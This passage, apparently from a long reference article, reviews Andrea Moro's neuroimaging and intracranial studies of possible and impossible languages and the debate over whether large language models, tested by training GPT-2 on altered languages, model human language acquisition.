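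Participants may also have treated the unreal rules as a puzzle because of how they learned them. Musso and colleagues stated the rules to them, which is not how anyone learns a first language. This worry applies less to the 2002 study, where participants had to infer the rules from examples and the difference still appeared.

A more serious problem is that all the participants were adults. They had spent twenty years or more using a language whose rules depend on structure, and had never used one whose rules depend on counting words. Broca's area might respond more strongly to structural rules because of that practice. Moro's side can reply that every known language has structural rules, so the practice itself needs explaining. That is a fair point, but it relies on comparing languages, which the experiments were supposed to improve on. Only studying children raised with an impossible language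 could settle the matter, and raising them that way would be unethical.

The contrast between the rules is also narrower than the one between hierarchical and linear grammar. To put an article right after its noun, a person has to recognise nouns and articles but need not group words into phrases. The 2002 experiment therefore compares rules that require counting with rules that don't. Testing the role of hierarchy directly would require possible rules that can only be followed by working out the phrases, like subject-verb agreement in "the pictures of the man are on the table". Chen and colleagues (2021) came closer to this by training one group on a hierarchical artificial grammar and another on a non-hierarchical one. They found that the hierarchical group made more use of Brodmann area 44, the rear part of Broca's area.

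### Is Broca's area specific to language?

Moro's own group produced some of the strongest evidence against a purely linguistic reading. In *Syntax without language* (2009), Tettamanti, Rotondi and colleagues had 16 Italian speakers learn patterns in a visuo-spatial task without words. In some patterns the elements had to stand at a fixed distance from each other, as in a linear rule, and in others the distance could vary. Brodmann area 44 became active only when participants learned the variable patterns, and a formal comparison with an earlier language experiment found the same effect in that area. The paper concludes that a single "grammar without words" serves several mental abilities. Tettamanti and Weniger had already written in 2003 that the network might respond to any task that requires hierarchical processing.

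If the 2009 study is right, the brain distinguishes between the two kinds of rule, but the distinction isn't specific to language. A general preference in how people learn patterns could then explain why human grammars lack linear rules. That explanation would still be biological, but it would differ from one based on a universal grammar that evolved for language alone.

Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) complicate both readings in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*. They first searched each person's Broca's area for spots that responded more to sentences than to lists of nonsense words, and for spots that responded more to the nonsense words, which are harder to remember. They then tested both sets of spots with tasks such as mental arithmetic, working memory and cognitive control. They found that Broca's area contains language-selective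 regions next to regions that respond to many kinds of demanding tasks.

The position of these regions varies from person to person. *The Extended Language Network* (2026), which draws on scans of 772 people, explains that a location fixed on an average brain will therefore mix language areas with their general-purpose neighbours. In studies that compare averaged brains, an effect in "Broca's area" could come from either kind of region, so the 2002 and 2003 results cannot show that the language system produced it. The overlap in the 2009 study might likewise come from two neighbouring regions blurred together by averaging, in which case there would be no single wordless grammar. Bulut (2023), in *Domain-general and domain-specific functional networks of Broca's area underlying language processing*, still found no consensus on whether the area is specific to language.

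A 2024 meta-analysis, *Elucidating a statistical learning brain network*, found that artificial and foreign grammars both engage the left inferior frontal gyrus, but that it responds to sequences that break the rules as well as to those that follow them. The region seems to help people both extract patterns and deal with violations, so activity there is harder to interpret as a sign that a rule is possible in a human language. However, *Continuous Theta-Burst Stimulation on the Left Posterior Inferior Frontal Gyrus* (2024) reports that disrupting the region with magnetic pulses made the processing of complex Mandarin sentences less stable, which is evidence that the region contributes to syntactic processing and isn't just active during it.

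### The argument in 2025

The case for impossible languages still depends on the original experiments. *Large language models are not about natural language* (December 2025) cites the 2002 and 2003 studies as converging evidence that the brain distinguishes possible from impossible languages, and describes them as showing selective inhibition of a network that includes Broca's area. That description goes further than the data, because the 2002 study found more activity for possible rules, which does not mean that impossible rules inhibited anything. The negative correlations in the 2003 study fit the description better, but a signal can also fall because a task has become easier with practice.

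Three months earlier, *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) had called the human evidence narrow. It accepts that no natural language has rules based on counting words, but argues that linguists still lack a solid theory of what is impossible in human grammar. It also agrees with Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist who wrote in 2023 that people often invoke impossible languages without giving empirical evidence for the idea. That criticism is too harsh if it includes Moro, who did run experiments. But those experiments tested only a handful of rules, mostly ones that count or reverse words, so they don't establish a list of impossible grammars.

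### Listening to inner speech

Scanners that measure blood flow are too slow to follow a sentence word by word, so for that Moro used recordings of electrical activity from patients whose treatment required electrodes on or in the brain.

In *Sound representation in higher language areas during language generation* (2015), the neurosurgeon Lorenzo Magrassi, Aromataris and colleagues recorded electrical signals from the brains of 16 Italian patients during operations for brain tumours. Surgeons keep such patients awake to find and spare the areas needed for speech. The patients read words and sentences aloud from a screen, then read the same items silently. Moro designed the sentences, and the team compared the electrical signals with the sound envelope, the rise and fall in the loudness of the speech.

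The brain signal matched the sound, and the match was best when the signal ran about 245 milliseconds ahead. The match also appeared during silent reading, when the team compared the signal with the sound of the same sentences read aloud earlier. The team found no such match in a parietal area that takes no part in producing language, or in the frontal lobe when three of the patients pressed a button instead of reading. When the team cut the signal into 90-millisecond pieces and shuffled them, the correlation fell by half.

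Magrassi and colleagues conclude that, in people who can hear, sound is central to language and not just a means of expressing it. They argue that the match between brain activity and sound during silent reading is not due to readers preparing to speak, because it comes about 90 milliseconds too early for the planning of speech sounds and movements, at a stage that other research links to grammar. This argument is reasonable, but the patients had just read the same sentences aloud, so some of the match may come from remembering how they had said them. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Chomsky's view that sound enters only when a speaker externalises a finished structure. The two could be reconciled if, as Artoni and colleagues say, words already carry their sounds when syntax begins to combine them.

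Researchers now use similar recordings to identify the words people say to themselves, aiming to help paralysed patients communicate. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* (2026) reports that some of the most accurate results come from the motor cortex, which suggests that plans for movement are also part of inner speech.

### Two phrases with one sound

Syntax is hard to record on its own if sound is present even in silent thought. Artoni and colleagues addressed this by using Italian phrases that sound the same but differ in structure. In "Pulisce la porta con l'acqua" ("she cleans the door with water"), "la porta" is a noun phrase meaning "the door". In "Domani la porta a casa" ("tomorrow she brings her home"), the same sounds form a verb phrase in which "la" means "her". The pronoun is the verb's object and, in Moro's kind of syntax, has moved left from the usual object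 position after the verb. The team copied one recording of "la porta" into both sentences, so listeners heard exactly the same sound.

The listeners were people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes deep in the brain to locate the source of their seizures. Of the 23 participants, the team excluded eight for abnormal recordings and five because none of their electrodes showed a relevant response. In the remaining ten, the phrases evoked fast activity, between 150 and 300 cycles per second, at 242 recording points. The response was stronger for the verb phrase at 74% of these points. More than half of the 242 points were in the temporal lobe and only 13 were in the inferior frontal gyrus. Many were in the hemisphere that is not dominant for language. This was a notable result for Moro, who had spent years studying Broca's area, and the team concluded that syntax involves a much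 wider network than expected.

The difference might reflect expectation instead of structure. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, and for "la" after "pulisce" the team calculated it as

S(la) = −log [P(pulisce la) / P(pulisce)]

from the frequencies of words and word pairs in a large collection of Italian web pages. "La" was significantly more surprising as a pronoun than as an article. Artoni and colleagues reply that the noun and the verb that followed did not differ in surprisal, yet the brain responses differed most clearly there. But a surprising pronoun could affect how the brain handles the next word. The team also chose its responsive points by comparing sentences of high and low surprisal, and 84% of the high-surprisal sentences contained verb phrases, so the method itself ties the two explanations together. The paper acknowledges that further work has to separate them.

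*Intracranial mapping of linguistic structure building during listening speech comprehension* (2026) addressed the same problem using speech with a regular rhythm of four syllables and two phrases per second, and looked for fast brain activity that kept time with each. It found 166 recording points that followed the syllables, mostly around the primary auditory cortex. Only 10 followed the phrases and 18 the sentences, mainly in frontal and temporal regions, including the inferior frontal lobe.

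## Work with Chomsky and the case against language models as models of human language

Chomsky wrote the foreword to *The Boundaries of Babel*, Moro's first book about the brain experiments, as Ghorbanpour and Khanalizadeh note in a review of its successor, *Impossible Languages*. The two men had been in contact since 1988, and in 2017 they published "Language, mind and brain" in *Nature Human Behaviour* with Angela Friederici, Robert Berwick and Johan Bolhuis. Bolhuis and Moro later cited it in *Large language models are not about natural language* for the view that the mind has a recursive procedure, one that can apply to its own results, for building hierarchical structures of thought, which people may or may not put into words.

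*The Secrets of Words* (2022) is a book-length conversation between Chomsky and Moro. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) cites the book and two of Moro's articles from 2023 for the argument that LLMs' success with human languages is no evidence of how people learn them, because LLMs can also learn patterns that no human could.

Chomsky made this argument in the *New York Times* in March 2023 with Jeffrey Watumull and Ian Roberts, Moro's co-author on symmetry. They wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that the only experiment behind such statements was a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers. The recurrent neural networks in that study, an older type than the ones in today's LLMs, learned subject-verb agreement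 even from reversed sentences.

### The argument from impossible languages

Moro, Matteo Greco and Stefano Cappa gave their own version later that year in *Large languages, impossible languages and human brains* (2023), a short viewpoint in the journal *Cortex*. They begin with two distinctions, between machines and humans and between competence and performance. The second matters because LLMs learn from text, which is a record of performance. The main argument then has three steps:

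1. The human brain responds differently to possible and impossible languages, as the experiments of 2002 and 2003 found.
2. LLMs have no equivalent of this difference.
3. LLMs are therefore unsuitable models of the human language faculty, especially for neurobiology.

In *Embodied syntax*, Moro (2023) draws a broader conclusion from the same premises, that impossible languages offer an objective way to tell machines from brains. He reasons that the structure of the brain determines which languages are impossible, and nothing in a machine seems to do so. His articles on AI treat it as a question about language and the brain and do not discuss risk or regulation.

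The second step may mean that nothing in an LLM's design rules out any language. The *Cortex* paper supports this reading, since it says the distinction "cannot be formulated by definition for LLM". Alternatively, the step may be a testable prediction that LLMs will learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. Moro's later texts also make this prediction.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, compare the design version to a familiar complaint about Ptolemy's astronomy. Ptolemy explained the planets' motions with epicycles, circles that move on other circles. Enough epicycles can reproduce any path, so a good fit doesn't show why planets move as they do. If neural networks can likewise imitate any pattern, their success with language is uninformative.

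The rules a network can represent are a poor guide to the rules it will learn. For example, no human language requires a well-formed word to contain an odd number of some sound. Transformers, the networks behind current LLMs, can represent such a rule but are unlikely to learn it in training, because a tiny change to the network's weights would break it. Futrell and Mahowald infer that LLMs and human languages share a bias against rules of this kind. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024), by Emmanuel Chemla and Ryan Nefdt, also disputes that a learner can be free of biases. These objections defeat the claim that an LLM favours no language over any other, but they do not show that its preferences match human ones. A preference is also weaker than the limits that universal grammar is supposed to impose.

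### Data, energy and the stages of childhood

Moro, Bolhuis, Stephen Crain and Sandiway Fong put the case to a wider audience in a one-page letter to *Nature*, *Three reasons why AI doesn't model human language* (2024). The first reason is that LLMs model the probabilities of text, whereas human language generates an unlimited number of hierarchical expressions. The second is that children need very little input to learn a language. The third is that LLMs are at least as good at generating impossible languages as real ones. Mind Matters reprinted the first two reasons.

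The same four researchers expanded on this in their December 2025 commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They call LLMs useless for linguistics and trace them back to 1913, when Andrey Markov calculated how often vowels and consonants alternate in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. They contrast the brain's 20 watts with the 70 megawatts that Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly needed to run 100,000 processors in Memphis. They also observe that children go through stages when they use structures absent from adult speech, and that nothing in LLM training resembles these stages.

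The energy comparison is the weakest of these points. The ratio is 3.5 million to one, but a data centre does far more than one person's talking, and its energy use has no bearing on which grammars a network can learn. The argument from data is better, though it applies mainly to the largest models. Researchers can train small models on about as many words as a child hears, and these learn some grammar, though less than a child does. Futrell and Mahowald accept that LLMs may not go through the same stages as children, but they think the way LLMs learn is still relevant to how language learning is possible at all.

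They reject the first reason outright. They argue that a system trained on strings of words can learn about more than strings, just as children who hear sound learn about more than sound. Probabilities are also compatible with hierarchy, since linguists have long used grammars that assign probabilities to phrase structures. They cite two experiments on turning statements into questions. In 2018, recurrent networks trained on this task learned a linear rule. In 2025, other researchers used the same data with a different training objective, and their models learned the hierarchical rule. This is a good answer to the claim that statistical learners can learn only the surface patterns of language. Whether a given LLM has learned the same structures as a person is a separate question that only detailed testing can settle.

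### Training models on impossible languages

In *A reply to Moro et alia's claim*, Manova responded to the third reason by asking which LLM had produced an impossible language and what data it had been trained on. Neither the *Cortex* paper nor the letter named such a model. She thought the experiment was not feasible for now, because nobody would spend millions of dollars training a model to produce something useless.

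Kallini and colleagues made the experiment practical by using GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that they could train from scratch in about a day. Their training text contained about 100 million English words, roughly what a child might encounter. A program altered every sentence by a fixed procedure, and the team trained five models on each altered version. They compared these with models trained on a control text, which was either ordinary English or something very close to it.

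Their main measure was perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts the next word in sentences it has not seen. For a text of N words it is

perplexity = 2^[−(1/N) Σ log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)]

where P is the probability the model gave to each word after seeing the words before it. (GPT-2 actually works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely words. Perplexity should fall faster and further for a language that is easier to learn.

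| Change to the English text | Perplexity compared with the control |
|---|---|
| Each sentence shuffled at random | Highest of all |
| All sentences of the same length shuffled in the same way | Second highest |
| Tokens shuffled within windows of ten, five or three | Higher, but less so for smaller windows |
| Every other token first, then the rest | Slightly higher |
| Sentence partly or wholly reversed | Slightly higher |
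| Verb ending moved four tokens or four words to the right | Almost the same |

The control had the lowest perplexity in every comparison. The last row is closest to Moro's own experiments because it involves counting. In the control text, a marker for singular or plural came straight after the verb, as in "He clean-S his very messy bookshelf". In one altered version the marker came four words later, after "bookshelf", and in another four tokens later, in the middle of "bookshelf".

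Only one token in the sentence has moved, so overall perplexity could hide a difference. Kallini and colleagues therefore also measured how well the models predicted the marker itself. The models predicted it best when it followed the verb directly, but they also learned both counting rules. Counting tokens was easier for them than counting words, which makes sense because GPT-2, unlike people, processes text as tokens.

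The team's explanation is information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to stand close together, which shuffling a sentence disrupts. Models trained to predict the next word do better when the useful evidence is nearby, and the same may be true of people, who also have to process speech as it arrives.

### How large is the difference?

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) reply that only the shuffled languages were really hard, for reasons unrelated to human grammar. A random shuffle leaves no word order to learn. Shuffling by sentence length gives each length its own arbitrary order, so the model has to learn many languages at once. They add that any learner good at some kinds of data must be bad at others, so failures prove little. They argue that success with even some impossible languages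 counts against LLMs as models of people.

Futrell and Mahowald, who both co-authored the GPT-2 study, answer that every altered version was harder than English. They are right, but the large differences came from languages so chaotic that no theory is needed to rule them out. The differences were small for reversal and counting, the kinds of rule in Moro's experiments. The study refutes "equal facility" as an absolute claim but not a milder version of it. The commentary by Moro and his colleagues relies on Bowers here but misdescribes the small differences as ones "between LLMs and human learners", although Kallini and colleagues tested no humans.

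Tim Hunter found a different problem in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024). The marker is next to the verb in the control text but several words away in the counting versions, so the models may have done worse because of the distance rather than the counting. According to *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Hunter argues that a fair test would compare the counting rule with a rule that also works over a distance but depends on phrases. He accepts that his objection leaves open how LLMs would do on that test. The objection also applies to the 2002 brain study, where only the impossible rules could separate an article from its noun or an auxiliary from its verb.

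Yang and colleagues repeated the shuffling and reversal experiments in 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences so that the content would match. Each natural language had lower perplexity than all its altered versions, except in Italian, where swapping every pair of neighbouring tokens lowered perplexity slightly, though not significantly. The results were less clear across languages, as natural Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder for GPT-2 than English with its words shuffled in groups of three.

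They also rearranged noun phrases into orders that no known language uses, such as "books three the fantastically interesting". As long as the phrase stayed together, perplexity did not distinguish these orders from attested ones. The models were thus sensitive to whether phrases remained intact, which is encouraging for those who see human-like biases in them. But the models did not reflect a well-known restriction on human languages.

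In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) got a result much closer to Moro's prediction. They trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each, giving 54 comparisons. The natural language was easier for the model in 28 of them, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). In seven of the nine languages, the fully reversed version was no harder than the original. Perplexity also varied far more between natural languages than between a language and its altered versions.

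This count gives every comparison equal weight, though some were unlikely to show much difference. One alteration only swapped the first and third tokens of each sentence. Ziv and colleagues also divided text into tokens differently from Kallini and colleagues and, unlike them, did not raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training. They acknowledge that such choices could have changed the outcome, but reasonably add that a measure whose outcome changes with the training settings is a poor basis for claims about human language.

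*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small reached a final loss, a measure of prediction error, of 0.83 on natural sentences, 1.63 with an odd-or-even rule for negation and 1.81 with reversed sentences. Reversal had a far larger effect than in the earlier studies, but the result rests on a single training run for each language, so it does little to settle the matter.

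Another approach tests whether trained models assign low probability to ungrammatical sentences. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* tested eight models, some much larger than GPT-2. "John was craving a glass of water cold" breaks a rule of English, while "a glass of cold laptops" is grammatical nonsense. Across the models, such nonsense received even lower probability than ungrammatical sentences, so low probability alone does not show that a sentence is ungrammatical. Futrell and Mahowald would agree, since in their own example GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "Snails died the old" than to "The ancient crustaceans expired", which has rarer words. They rely on comparisons in which only the grammar differs.

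### Learning a rule and processing it as language

In their response to the commentaries, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald point out that participants in Moro's 2003 experiment learned the impossible rules of the unreal Italian about as well and as quickly as the rules of the real one. If learning an impossible language disqualified a system as a model of human language, it would disqualify those participants too.

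Moro can reply that, to judge by the brain scans, the human participants learned the rule by other means. If so, perplexity curves measure the wrong thing, whatever they show. The human evidence concerns how the brain handles a rule while someone is learning it, whereas the evidence from LLMs mostly concerns how easily the models learn it. Both sides have blurred this distinction. Moro and his co-authors cite learning curves when these favour them, and their opponents use the same curves to answer a claim originally based on brain scans.

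One experiment by Kallini and colleagues comes closer to a brain scan. They gave a model the start of a sentence with a singular subject, replaced part of its internal activity with activity from the same sentence with a plural subject, and checked whether it now predicted the plural marker. By repeating this at each layer and word, they could trace how information about number moved through the network. It moved in a similar way whether the marker came right after the verb or a fixed number of words later, although the models developed this mechanism sooner when the marker came right after the verb. In people, the two kinds of rule were associated with different patterns of brain activity.

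This result favours Moro more than anything in the learning curves does, although Kallini and colleagues present it as evidence that models find natural solutions to unnatural rules. It is only suggestive, because the method tracked information about singular and plural, not the counting itself. A closer parallel would be to find the parts of a model that handle ordinary syntax and see whether they also handle counting.

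Moro compares LLMs with the human language faculty. He thinks this faculty cannot handle impossible languages and that people use general problem-solving for them instead. But an LLM might be more like a whole person, who has both a language faculty and general problem-solving abilities. Its ability to learn a counting rule would then be unsurprising, and researchers would again have to look inside the model.

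Moro's argument concerns whether LLMs learn language as humans do, not how capable they are. A system could write, program and reason better than any human and still learn language differently, so recent advances in AI do not refute him, and his argument gives no grounds for expecting LLMs to fail at any practical task. Futrell and Mahowald think fluent conversation is evidence of real linguistic knowledge, and it is hard to disagree, but a system can know a language without having acquired it the way a child does.

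Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, propose training models on matched pairs of possible and impossible languages, including the pairs Hunter describes. Wherever a model fails to separate them, they would change its design rather than treat the question as a pass-or-fail test. For example, current LLMs have nearly perfect memory for long stretches of text, and weakening that memory might make them favour more human-like grammars. The plan needs an agreed set of impossible languages, and Kallini and Potts point to Moro's work for clear cases close to real languages.
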